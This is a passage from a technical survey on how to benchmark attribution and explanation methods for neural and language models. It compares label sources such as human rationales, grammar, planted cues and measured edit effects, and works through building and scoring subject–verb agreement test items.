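| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
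| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

LRP scores 0.15 higher than integrated gradients with the narrow label but only 0.04 higher with the wide one, and slightly lower when every object counts. A wide label can therefore hide a real difference between methods. A text benchmark would have the same problem if it accepted any word in "The keys to the cabinet" instead of requiring "keys".

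These figures are best cases, because Arras and colleagues tried several versions of most methods and ten ways of combining a pixel's three colour values, then kept whatever scored highest on the simple questions. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with an average colour as the baseline but only 0.27 with black. Someone without the right answers couldn't make these choices so well. Designers of text benchmarks should choose each method's settings on one set of items and report results on another.

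To check that the model used the target object, Arras and colleagues separately analysed questions about colour, which the model can get only from the object itself. LRP scored 0.87 on these questions and 0.85 on all simple questions, and they conclude that the model mainly uses the target whatever the question. But this check uses attribution methods to validate the labels used to grade those methods. It would be better to repaint the target and check that the answer changes, then repaint other objects and check that it stays the same.

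The results of Arras and colleagues also contradict those of an earlier test, which replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether the explanations changed. Grad-CAM passed that test and guided backpropagation failed it. Arras and colleagues suspect that the earlier test was too far removed from real predictions. But the two tests measure different things, and Grad-CAM's low scores partly reflect its coarse resolution. The share of its highest-scoring pixels that fell on the target rose from 0.17 to 0.55 when the target covered more than 1,000 pixels. A method that scores whole phrases would be at a similar disadvantage if a benchmark labelled single tokens.

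### The same images with different labels

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset called BAM by pasting objects into scenes. They trained one model to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same images. If a picture shows a dog in a bedroom, the dog should matter more to the first model than to the second, so they can test attribution methods without knowing exactly how important the dog is to either model. They found that some widely used methods are more likely than others to give high scores to features that matter little to the model.

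A text version could use restaurant reviews, with one model trained to predict the reviewer's opinion and another to predict the cuisine. "Delicious" should score higher for the opinion model than for the cuisine model, and "sushi" should do the reverse. The builder would have to pair every opinion with every cuisine equally often, because otherwise "sushi" might help to predict both. This comparison doesn't require knowing the exact score each word should get, but it can't show whether a method ranks the words within one review correctly.

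### Graphs with more than one sufficient clue

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as people and their contacts. In a common test, researchers attach copies of a small pattern to a larger graph, train a model to recognise the nodes in those copies, and check whether an explanation method selects the pattern. In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber and colleagues (2021) argue that this test can mark a good explanation as wrong, because the model may have solved the task another way.

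*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) gives an example in which the pattern is a "house", a square with a triangle as its roof. The house leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so does the square or the triangle alone. A method that selected only the roof could be right about the model and still score lower for leaving out the square. The size of an explanation matters too because, as *BAGEL* (2022) points out, the whole input is always a faithful explanation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes searching for the most compact pattern that works for the particular model and using that as the label. This fits the label to the model but doesn't settle what to do when two different patterns work equally well.

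"These keys" has the same problem. A builder can detect it by neutralising the clues separately and then together. "Sheep" is useful here because its singular and plural forms are the same. The table gives invented values for a model's logit for "are" minus its logit for "is".

| Start of the sentence | Clues to the plural | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| These keys | Both words | 3.0 |
| The keys | Noun only | 2.7 |
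| These sheep | "These" only | 2.6 |
| The sheep | None | 0.2 |

Removing either clue alone barely changes the preference, but removing both almost eliminates it. The benchmark should then accept either word as correct or leave the item out.

The last row also helps with another problem that Faber and colleagues identified, which *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises. A model with two possible answers may give one by default and switch only if it finds evidence for the other, so the pattern for the default answer has no influence. Changing "keys" to "key" wouldn't reveal such a default, because the answer would change from "are" to "is" with or without one. If "The sheep" also produced a strong preference for "are", the builder would know the model didn't need a plural noun to choose it.

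Faber and colleagues also warn about explanations that are correct for trivial reasons. A method that always selects a node's nearest neighbours might find the pattern without examining the model. A method's failure is also uninformative if the model performs poorly or if its architecture forces it to use irrelevant parts of the graph. They recommend artificial datasets designed to avoid these problems. A valid test needs an accurate model that relies on the labelled evidence for every answer and has no other way to reach that answer. A simple rule must also be unable to locate that evidence.

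Their three datasets are named infection, community and saturation in the code. To illustrate the conditions with an infection task, suppose a model has to predict how many contacts separate a person from the nearest infected person. If two chains of contacts tie for shortest, either is enough to determine the answer, so a fair test would use only people with a single shortest chain.

### Parts of a language model

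Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods for finding which parts of a language model perform a task. It covers four tasks and five models in two tracks. The circuit track tests methods for finding the components and connections that matter most for a task. The causal-variable track tests methods for finding where the model's internal vectors carry a particular piece of information, such as which option in a multiple-choice question is correct.

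Both tracks use counterfactual inputs, which are prompts similar to the original but with a different answer. As in CausalGym, researchers can copy the model's activations on one prompt into its run on the other, which is less likely to put the model in an unfamiliar state than setting the activations to zero.

A text benchmark can use the same kind of input to check its items, but it shouldn't use the other half of a pair as an attribution method's baseline. Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any token that is the same in the input and the baseline. If the baseline for "The keys to the cabinet" were "The key to the cabinet", "keys" would be the only token that could score anything other than zero.

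*MIB* includes a model that researchers trained to follow a set procedure, so they know its circuit and can compare it with the one a method finds. For ordinary models, they keep only the connections the method ranks highest and measure how well the remaining circuit does the task or matches the full model. This is a form of deletion test and has some of the same weaknesses, but the known circuit provides a separate check. Text benchmarks could also include a few models with hand-built or planted mechanisms alongside ordinary ones.

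In the circuit track, the best methods either estimated each part's effect from gradients or learned which parts to keep. DAS did best in the causal-variable track, although part of its lead may come from its training on the desired outputs, as in CausalGym. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split internal vectors into separate features, did no better than the original vectors.

### Invented facts in training documents

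Training-data attribution methods score training documents instead of the words in a prompt. Yu, Wang and colleagues introduced the Controlled Attribution Benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) to find out why these methods fail. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, which it could learn only from the documents they supplied. They then made many versions of the dataset, intending to change one property at a time.

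In one task, each fact says that an invented function always returns the same value. For example, *f2* returns *v2* for any number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 50 documents about each function, in styles ranging from tutorials to cheat sheets. The model has to complete "The output of *f2*(67) is", a wording that none of these documents uses. In a harder version, each document has a matching distractor, a single line that uses exactly that wording and gives the same answer but names a different function.

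The other task teaches rules for sorting objects. A suitcase goes to the "Birch" queue if it has a red strap and to "Cedar" if it doesn't, whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked.

Yu and colleagues measure recall, which for a fact stated in ten documents is the share of those documents that the method ranks in its top ten. The gradient-based method TRAK had a recall of 0.88 with one document per function, but 0.07 with 50. EK-FAC, which also estimates the curvature of the training loss, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Yu and colleagues conclude that redundancy consistently makes attribution worse, but some weak methods improved slightly. For example, a simple dot product of gradients rose from 0.01 to 0.11.

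Some of the decline may come from fewer repetitions of each document. Every model in this comparison trained for about 1,000 steps, so each document appeared 200 times when there was one per function but only 4 times when there were 50.

Distractors lowered recall more, cutting EK-FAC's average from 0.59 to 0.06 and TRAK's from 0.36 to zero. But the distractors were only about 12 tokens long, compared with about 250 for the real documents, and the standard score averages over a document's tokens, which favours short documents. When Yu and colleagues summed the token scores instead, EK-FAC's recall with distractors rose to 0.44. Much of the apparent effect of similar wording is therefore an effect of length. A text benchmark should match its distractors to the real evidence in length and position.

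The distractors' labels are also doubtful. Each distractor ends with the correct answer to a test question, so training on it may make the model more likely to give that answer. If so, a method that ranks it highly isn't wrong. Retraining without one function's distractors would show whether they had this effect.

### Why relevant tokens get lost

Yu and colleagues found two changes that greatly improved recall. The first concerns the loss, the quantity whose gradient the methods use. If *p* is the probability of the correct token, the usual loss is −log *p*. They replaced it with the negative log-odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The two gradients differ only by a factor:

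gradient of usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of negative log-odds

Once the model has learned a document well, it may assign a probability of 0.99 to the token that states the fact. The usual gradient is then only a hundredth as large as the other one, so the most useful token hardly affects the document's score. The second change averages only the ten highest token scores in each document, so that hundreds of irrelevant tokens don't dilute the result. The table gives average recall with neither change, with each alone and with both.

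| Task | Method | Neither | Top ten tokens only | Log-odds only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Gradient dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions | TrackStar | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Functions with distractors | Gradient dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Functions with distractors | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
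| Functions with distractors | TrackStar | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Sorting rules | Gradient dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Sorting rules | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Sorting rules | TrackStar | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

For the six methods that could use both changes, the two together raised recall by between 35 percentage points (TrackStar) and 72 (the gradient dot product), averaged over all three settings. Keeping only the top tokens had little effect by itself, except with EK-FAC. Dilution can affect word scores too, especially in long prompts, so a text benchmark should report both the decisive word's rank and its share of the total.

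### Whether the labelled evidence was needed

A search program that only matches words, with no access to the model, averaged a recall of 0.96 to 1.00 on these tasks. High recall is therefore weak evidence that a method reveals anything about the model. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tries to make word matching less effective by adding "anti-documents" to a set of 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. These are versions of the articles that keep the topic and much of the wording but remove or alter the facts needed for the answer. The best text-search baseline put a correct source in its top ten only 37.3 per cent of the time, averaged over plain and disguised questions. In an agreement test, "The cabinet for the keys" could play a similar role, because it contains the same two nouns as "The keys to the cabinet" but "cabinet" determines the verb.

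The sorting rules come with a useful check on the model. Yu and colleagues changed one property of an object at a time and computed:

selectivity = share of answers that change with the deciding property − share that change with an irrelevant one

Selectivity was only 12 per cent for models with one document per rule, so the main comparison excluded them. Selectivity rose to 90 per cent with 50 documents per rule. The same check would suit almost any text benchmark.

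The sorting questions could also be used to test word attributions. In a question about a bag that "is torn; has a red strap; is heavy; is not locked", the red strap decides the answer and the other properties are plausible distractors. Yu and colleagues have released the fine-tuned models, so most of the work needed to build such a test is already done. The main drawback is that fine-tuning damaged the models. One trained on the sorting rules scored 33.9 per cent on a general-knowledge test, down from 49.5 per cent for the original.

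They also tried their changes on an existing benchmark of real facts, where annotations mark the training examples that state each fact. After they removed all 11,522 examples marked for 50 chosen facts and retrained the model, its accuracy on those facts fell by only 9 percentage points. Removing the same number of examples chosen by the improved EK-FAC instead lowered accuracy by 46 points, although these included on average only 28 per cent of the examples marked for each fact. Part of that fall was indirect, since accuracy on other facts of the same types also dropped by 14 points.

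## What each kind of ground truth can and cannot establish

The annotators in that last test may well have correctly identified the training examples that state each fact, even though removing those examples did relatively little damage. A label can describe a text accurately but be a poor guide to how a model processes it. The five main sources of labels differ in how much they show about the model and in what a researcher has to assume.

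| Source of the label | What it certifies | What a researcher must assume | Models | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-marked rationales | What people accept as evidence for the answer | The model uses the same evidence, and the annotators marked all of it | Any that does the task | Two or three annotators per text, sometimes experts |
| Grammar | Which word determines the correct form | The model relies on that word, and the parser found it | Any that gets the form right | Low, once the parsing software works |
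| Cues planted in training data | The model needs the cue to answer correctly | The method will do as well on ordinary evidence | Only ones the researcher can train | A training run for each kind of cue |
| Rules built into a model | Exactly what the model computes | There is one right way to divide the output among the words, and the result applies to trained models | Small artificial ones | Expert work on every model |
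| Measured effect of an edit | How far this model's output moved between two texts | The edit changed only what it was meant to change | Any that the researcher can run | Writing and checking the edits |

### Human rationales in ERASER

ERASER, the source of the usual deletion metrics, is also the standard collection of human labels. DeYoung and colleagues gathered seven datasets in which annotators had marked the passage supporting each answer, called the rationale. The texts range from sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens to medical trial reports averaging 4,761.

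For six of the datasets, average agreement between two or three annotators ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that people agree fairly well about what counts as evidence. Doctors marked the trial reports, but there was no second set of annotations to compare with theirs.

Annotators can agree and still leave out words that matter. The original film-review annotators had not necessarily marked every piece of evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues paid for exhaustive labels on the test reviews. The instructions can also exclude relevant words. In e-SNLI, annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the "neither" pairs, they could mark words only in the second sentence. Given "A man plays a guitar" and "A man plays a guitar at a wedding", they could mark "wedding", but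 a reader needs both sentences to tell that the wedding is new information.

The next table compares two attribution methods on the same models and texts. It reports each method's agreement with the human labels and its comprehensiveness, which is measured by deletion. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Dataset | Agreement: attention | LIME | Random | Comprehensiveness: attention | LIME | Random |
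|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical trials | 0.506 | 0.014 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| Yes/no questions | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Fact checking | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
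| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention agrees with people more than LIME does on five of the seven datasets, but LIME has higher comprehensiveness on all seven. On the common-sense questions, LIME agrees with people less than random scores do, yet has three times their comprehensiveness. The first two rows are weaker evidence because those models were poor at the task (their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were below 0.5) and deleting any words hardly changed their predictions. LIME also works by removing words, so its higher comprehensiveness may come partly from its similarity to the deletion test.

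ERASER provides better evidence that human labels can miss what a model uses. It includes rationale models, which select words from a text and classify it from those words alone. On e-SNLI, a version trained to imitate the annotators' selections had an F1 score of 0.917 for classification and 0.692 for agreement with those selections. A version trained without them scored 0.903 for classification but only 0.379 for agreement. The second version classified nearly as well using only its own, quite different selections, so an attribution method that ranked the annotators' words highest would often have been wrong about it.

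### Labels for the text and labels for the model

An experiment by Ju and colleagues shows how large the gap can be in an ordinary model. They trained BERT on school reading tests, each with a passage, a question and four possible answers, and it got 65.7 per cent right. When they blanked out the questions, the model gave the same answer as before in 64.0 per cent of cases, usually with a fall in confidence of less than 0.1. Any sensible annotator would mark words in the question as necessary. The passage and options may contain duplicate evidence, so the result doesn't prove that the model ignores a question when it has one. But there would be no good reason for a benchmark to penalise an explanation method that gave the question a low score.

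Grammar labels have a milder form of the same weakness, because a rule of English holds whether or not a model has learned it. When a label is certain for a model, the model has usually been built for the test. Planting a cue requires new training, and setting the weights by hand produces a model with no practical use.

A useful model can be trained so that it is easier to test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, which learned to fill in masked text, so a mask token is a familiar sign of missing information. In their own comparison, its developers say, it comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The training makes deletion a fairer test of this model, but it doesn't supply a list of the words a correct explanation should identify.

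Measured effects come closest to avoiding the tension. They describe the actual model, whatever its size, and need no assumption about how it processes English. Their main weakness is that measuring an effect is itself a kind of attribution.

### Circular tests

Suppose a model's logit for "are" minus its logit for "is" is 2.7 after "The keys to the cabinet" and −2.4 after "The key to the cabinet". The measured effect of the noun's number is then 5.1. An attribution method that switches the number of each noun and reruns the model will also give "keys" a score of 5.1. Because this method repeats the benchmark's own measurement, it will match the benchmark exactly on "cabinet" and every other noun, and would do so even for a model that had learned no grammar.

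Switching the noun shows directly what the model would do with a singular noun, and no attribution method can improve on that. But the switching method's perfect score contains no information, and the other methods' scores show only how closely they approximate a switch. Those scores are still useful for judging fast methods, since a single gradient calculation can estimate the effects of thousands of switches that would take too long to run.

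The same thing happens when the operations are merely similar. Ju and colleagues found this when they compared three methods on a BERT film-review classifier and varied how the test altered 20 per cent of the words. Besides erasure, they tried input marginalisation, which replaces a word with others to which BERT assigns high probability, and HEDGE, which scores a phrase by replacing everything else with padding tokens. Higher scores are better throughout.

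| Method | Test deletes top words | Test replaces top words | Test pads unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Input marginalisation | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method ranks first on the test that most resembles it. The same methods came first when Ju and colleagues summarised the results with a different metric, so the ranking depends on how each test alters the words.

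A benchmark can reduce the problem by using measured effects only to decide which items to keep, then scoring methods on whether they rank the labelled word first. Some bias toward erasure remains, because this filtering drops items with redundant evidence, on which erasure does badly.

Other kinds of label also have shortcuts. A parser could score perfectly on grammar labels without examining the model, and a classifier trained to imitate annotators could do the same on human rationales. A search for rare strings would find every planted "#0". These shortcuts are arguably worse than the noun-switching method because they don't even run the model. A benchmark should publish the obvious shortcut's score for each kind of label, so readers can see how little a high score might require.

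### Why the rankings disagree

Benchmarks define the right answer in many ways, so conflicting results are unsurprising. Finding the cause of a conflict requires comparing results from two tests that differ in only one respect, and existing tests allow a few such comparisons.

| Comparison | Change in ranking | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Planted single token, LSTM and BERT | Gradient times input finds it every time on the LSTM and 29 per cent of the time on BERT | Model |
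| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 and Llama | ALTI-Logit leads on GPT-2, AttnLRP on Llama | Mostly the model |
| Subject–verb agreement on Llama, four metrics | AttnLRP leads on three and falls below random scores on the fourth | Metric |
| Film reviews in ERASER | Attention beats LIME on human labels and loses on deletion | Label, plus LIME's resemblance to the test |
| Planted tokens and gendered words, both on BERT | Gradient length beats integrated gradients on the first; integrated gradients leads on the second | Unclear: label, training and metric all differ |

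The model seems to matter at least as much as the kind of label. For BERT, two kinds of label agree, since gradient length easily beats gradient times input both on planted tokens and on the grammar labels in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

A method's settings can also cause conflicting results. In another team's test on the same film reviews, attribution methods found a planted token only 12 to 13 per cent of the time. Bastings and colleagues blame that team's choice to average each gradient's components. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because averaged gradients still found the token about 41 per cent of the time in Bastings and colleagues' own test.

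### Different methods may answer different questions

In *The Attribution Contract* (May 2026), Nguyen offers another explanation, that many disagreements about attributions in generative models arise because researchers don't state the question they are asking. He asks them to specify five things: the model score they are explaining, what they hold fixed, which output they are explaining, how the model generates text, and which tokens may receive credit.

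His example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive credit, most goes to "black". Both results are reasonable, but a reader who mistook the first for the second would conclude that the English sentence hardly mattered.

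The revised version, *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measures how much such choices matter. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a model's short answers to 120 factual questions. When every token was eligible for attribution, the model's own earlier words received 29 per cent of it, the question 25 per cent, and formatting tokens most of the rest. He then changed the setup and compared the rankings of the prompt's tokens.

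| Change | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All earlier tokens eligible → only the prompt | 0.63 |
| Logit → probability | 0.62 |
| Logit → logarithm of the probability | 0.57 |
| Logarithm of the probability → probability | 0.47 |

The last row is the most surprising, because a token's probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together.

Some of this reordering may be numerical error. The scores from integrated gradients should add up to the change in output from the baseline, but on this model the median discrepancy was 47 per cent of that change, even with 200 steps. The model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and which ones it uses can change abruptly from one step to the next. Rerunning the same question with a different number of steps would show how much numerical error alone changes the ranking. The study also covers only one attribution method.

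However, the discrepancy supports Nguyen's wider point. Integrated gradients fails on this model when judged by whether its scores add up, but its ranking beat random rankings for 91 per cent of the output tokens when judged by deletion. Nguyen concludes that researchers should evaluate a method together with the question it is supposed to answer. A fair test would alter only the tokens that can receive credit, hold the rest fixed, and measure the same score that the method explains.

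Surprisingly, Nguyen's list has no separate entry for the baseline. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026), which deals with images, argues that an attribution explains the difference between the current output and the output for the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients explains why the model prefers "are" to "is" after this text instead of after no text. With "The key to the cabinet" as the baseline, it explains the effect of one noun's number. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for reporting attributions includes both the baseline and whether the scores apply to tokens, words or larger units.

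*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) similarly says that disagreements in research on scoring training data are usually about which hypothetical change is being studied, and seldom about the quality of the estimates.

The argument that a method addresses a different question excuses a bad result only where reasonable questions have different answers. Without that limit, it could excuse any bad result. If a planted token alone decides the label, an explanation should rank it first whether the target is a logit or a probability and whether the baseline is zeros or mask tokens. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline ranked that token first in only 29 per cent of film reviews classified by BERT, which a developer looking for shortcuts can fairly call a failure.

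### Whether one leaderboard makes sense

Without shared tests, researchers tend to find that their own methods perform best. ALTI-Logit, LRP and AttnLRP had each come first in an earlier comparison, but when Arras and colleagues tested all three on the same sentences, their ranking depended on the model. This is a good reason to publish results in one place.

Combining ERASER's two measures into one number is hard to justify, because the ranking of attention against LIME would depend on how each measure is weighted, and no fact about the models could settle the weights. DeYoung and colleagues call their leaderboard a "results board" and favour no single metric.

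A ranking of explanation methods is meaningful only for one stated question, one model and one kind of label. Choosing a method from dozens of these small rankings can be hard. Developers could start with the ranking closest to their purpose, such as finding shortcuts in a classifier, and check that the method doesn't do far worse on similar ones. A shared table of results also helps rule methods out. Developers would need a very good reason to use a method that does no better than random scores on planted tokens, grammar and measured effects in the same model.

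### Which labels to combine

Grammar and measured effects work best together. We can tell from grammar which word should matter without running the model, and editing that word shows whether it changes this model's output. If both identify "keys", a researcher has good evidence that the model uses the noun's number to choose between "is" and "are" in that sentence. They don't establish how much of the credit "keys" should get, or that "the" and "to" should get none.

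Planted cues combine well with measured effects because the accuracy check covers the test set as a whole, while removing the cue from a single text shows whether it mattered there. Human rationales should stay in a separate column as a measure of plausibility, unless an edit confirms that the model responds to the marked words. Hand-built models are most useful for catching faults in a method's design or code, and their results shouldn't be averaged with those from ordinary models.

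If a method does well on several kinds of label in the same model, its success is unlikely to come from an error in any one of them. The labels could still share a bias. Most favour cases in which a single word decides the answer, so even if they all agreed, researchers would learn little about how the method handles evidence spread over a paragraph. When the labels disagree about an item, researchers can still use it to study the model, but they shouldn't use it to grade attribution methods until they know the reason for the disagreement.

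## How to build, check and score a test item

Subject–verb agreement items are the easiest way to combine grammar with measured effects, because one edit to each noun shows whether the model follows the rule. For example, a model could continue "The key to the cabinets" with "is" or "are". A builder would write all four combinations of singular and plural nouns and, for each one, record the model's logit for "is" minus its logit for "are". All the numbers for this item in this section are invented.

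| Start of the sentence | Logit for "is" minus logit for "are" |
|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | 4.0 |
| The key to the cabinets | 3.0 |
| The keys to the cabinet | −2.5 |
| The keys to the cabinets | −4.5 |

The model ranks the correct verb higher in every version. In "The key to the cabinets", making the subject plural lowers the difference by 7.5 and reverses the ranking, so the model responds to the subject's number. Making the attractor singular raises the difference by 1.0. The attractor is irrelevant under the rules of English, but a plural one shifts this model slightly toward "are". A small negative score for "cabinets" would therefore be correct, and a test that required zero would count it as an error.

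A benchmark shouldn't require exact scores, though. Changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" lowers the difference by 1.0 after "key" but by 2.0 after "keys", so an attribution has no single effect to match. Testing the order and sign of the scores is safer. The subject has a larger effect than the attractor in every version (6.5 or 7.5, compared with 1.0 or 2.0).

The builder also has to record which verb's logit is subtracted from the other's. If the target stays "is" minus "are" in the plural versions, the subject should get a large negative score and would come last in a ranking from highest to lowest. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* avoids this by always subtracting the lower verb logit from the higher one.

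### Labelling every word

The other three words get scores too, so they need labels. The builder should first measure how much the logit difference moves when nothing relevant changes, using edits that keep each noun's number, such as "code" for "key" or "cupboards" for "cabinets". Suppose 20 such edits move the difference by at most 0.6. If they are a fair sample, another harmless edit would exceed 0.6 only about once in 21 times, so 0.6 is a reasonable threshold for a real effect.

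| Word | Replacement | New difference | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | My | 3.1 | +0.1 | Irrelevant |
| key | keys | −4.5 | −7.5 | Decisive |
| to | for | 2.8 | −0.2 | Unknown |
| to | and | −3.5 | −6.5 | Unknown |
| the | my | 2.9 | −0.1 | Irrelevant |
| cabinets | cabinet | 4.0 | +1.0 | Opposing |

A word is decisive if changing it reverses the model's preference, and opposing if changing it strengthens the preference by more than the threshold. It is irrelevant if several suitable replacements all leave the difference within the threshold (the table shows only one replacement per word). All other words are labelled unknown.

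In "The key to the cabinets", "to" is unknown because the result depends on what replaces it. With "for", the sentence still needs "is", but with "and" it needs "are". There is no good reason to grade an attribution against one replacement rather than the other.

None of these four labels fits "cabinet" in "The key to the cabinet", because the word adds 1.0 to the preference for "is" but doesn't determine it. A fifth label, "supporting", would allow such a word some credit as long as it ranks below the decisive word.

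Words that look irrelevant are worth testing because people are poor at guessing which words a model ignores. Poerner and colleagues give an example from a collection of newsgroup posts, where the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A human annotator didn't mark the name as evidence that a post was about electronics, but LRP did. Poerner and colleagues think the classifier had probably learned the association. Replacing the name with another surname would have shown whether it had.

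### Scoring two attributions

Suppose two attribution methods explain why the model preferred "is" after "The key to the cabinets".

| Method | The | key | to | the | cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The next table gives their results on the metrics from the agreement benchmark and on an added check of the attractor's sign. The last column gives the average result for random scores that are equally likely to be positive or negative.

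| Measure | A | B | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 pointing | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Relevance mass | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Negative score for "cabinets" | Yes | No | Half the time |

Top-2 pointing can't distinguish the methods, because both give "key" one of their two highest scores. A scores higher on reciprocal rank and relevance mass, and only A gives the attractor the correct sign. B's reciprocal rank of 0.5 is barely above chance.

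A method can distribute the right total among the wrong words, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual scores are right. B's scores add up to 3.0, the value of the target, while A's add up to 2.0. A user might take B's total as a sign of quality because some methods, such as integrated gradients, guarantee the total of their scores.

B's score depends heavily on the label for "The". If the builder hadn't tested that word and had left untested words out of the scoring, B's largest mistake wouldn't have counted. "Key" would have ranked first among B's remaining words, and B's relevance mass would have doubled to 0.67, even with "to" and the second "the" still counted. Amara and colleagues suggest scoring the decisive words separately from the rest, which avoids inventing labels for untested words. A benchmark that does this should also publish the share of words that have labels,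 since a method can look good because few of its mistakes count.

### Baselines and uncertainty

Random scores are a weak baseline when every sentence has the same structure. A rule that ranks words in the order they appear would match B's reciprocal rank of 0.5. A rule that chooses the first noun would get a perfect score on this item and every other item from the same template. The set therefore needs sentences such as "According to the guards, the key to the cabinets", in which the first noun is not the subject. Results for these simple rules should appear beside those of the explanation methods being tested.

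The uncertainty of a result depends on more than the number of items. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* reports a standard deviation of 0.002 for the reciprocal rank of random scores on GPT-2. This measures how much the random scores vary on a fixed set of sentences, not how much a method's result would change with different sentences.

For generated items, that second kind of uncertainty can be much larger than it looks. If a method fails on one sentence from a template, it will often fail on the others. With *m* items per template and a correlation of *ρ* between the results for two items from the same template, the usual formula for clustered samples is:

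effective number of items = total number of items ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If 1,000 items come from 20 templates and items from the same template have a correlation of 0.2, they carry about as much information as 93 independent items. The standard error for a method that is right half the time rises from 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Adding templates would help much more than adding nouns. To compare two methods, a builder should run them on the same items and repeatedly recompute the difference on random samples of whole templates.

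### Words split into tokens

The versions of an item should have the same number of tokens, because an extra token moves every later word to a new position. A plural noun may need one more token than its singular, so the builder has to check each noun with the tokenizer of each model. The builder also has to check that each verb form is a single token, because the contrast compares one logit for each form.

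Natural sentences can't always meet this standard. In the agreement benchmark, the subject was a single token in 96.7 per cent of the items for BERT, 89.4 per cent for Llama and 85.1 per cent for GPT-2, and a few subjects had as many as seven tokens. A long subject is easier to find if any of its tokens counts as a hit. If a sentence has five tokens and the scores are random, a one-token subject gets the top score 20 per cent of the time and a two-token subject 40 per cent.

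Amara and colleagues suggest giving a split word the average score of its tokens. Suppose "padlock" is the decisive word and its two tokens score 0.9 and 0.7, while a one-token word elsewhere scores 1.0. The average puts "padlock" second with 0.8, but the sum puts it first with 1.6. Summing makes more sense for methods whose scores divide up a total, because the word should get everything its parts received. For gradient length, which is never negative, summing gives words with more tokens an advantage. Benchmark designers should fix the rule for each method in advance and apply it to the random scores too.

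Neither rule works well if the method scores each token while leaving the rest of the word in place. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability of the model's response given the full prompt with its average probability when the token being scored could be anything. The average gives more weight to tokens that fit the rest of the prompt. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, so a token that makes the response four times as probable scores 1.4.

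In one of their prompts, the models split "Passage" into two tokens but kept "Question" whole, and "Passage" got lower scores. This may be because "Pass" makes "age" easy to guess, so neither part seems to add much. The evidence is weak, because the words were also in different positions and the study used only seven prompts. But the problem is real, and adding two low scores wouldn't solve it. Amara and colleagues also suggest treating all the tokens of a word as a single player, which the method keeps or removes together. This would solve the problem, at least for methods based on SHAP.

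### When the model chooses the wrong verb

Suppose another model gives "The key to the cabinets" a difference of −1.5, so it prefers "are". Changing "cabinets" to "cabinet" raises the difference to 2.0, and changing "key" to "keys" lowers it to −4.5. For this model "cabinets" is decisive, because changing it reverses the preference, and "key" is an opposing word. An attribution method that ranked "key" first would agree with the grammar but be wrong about the model.

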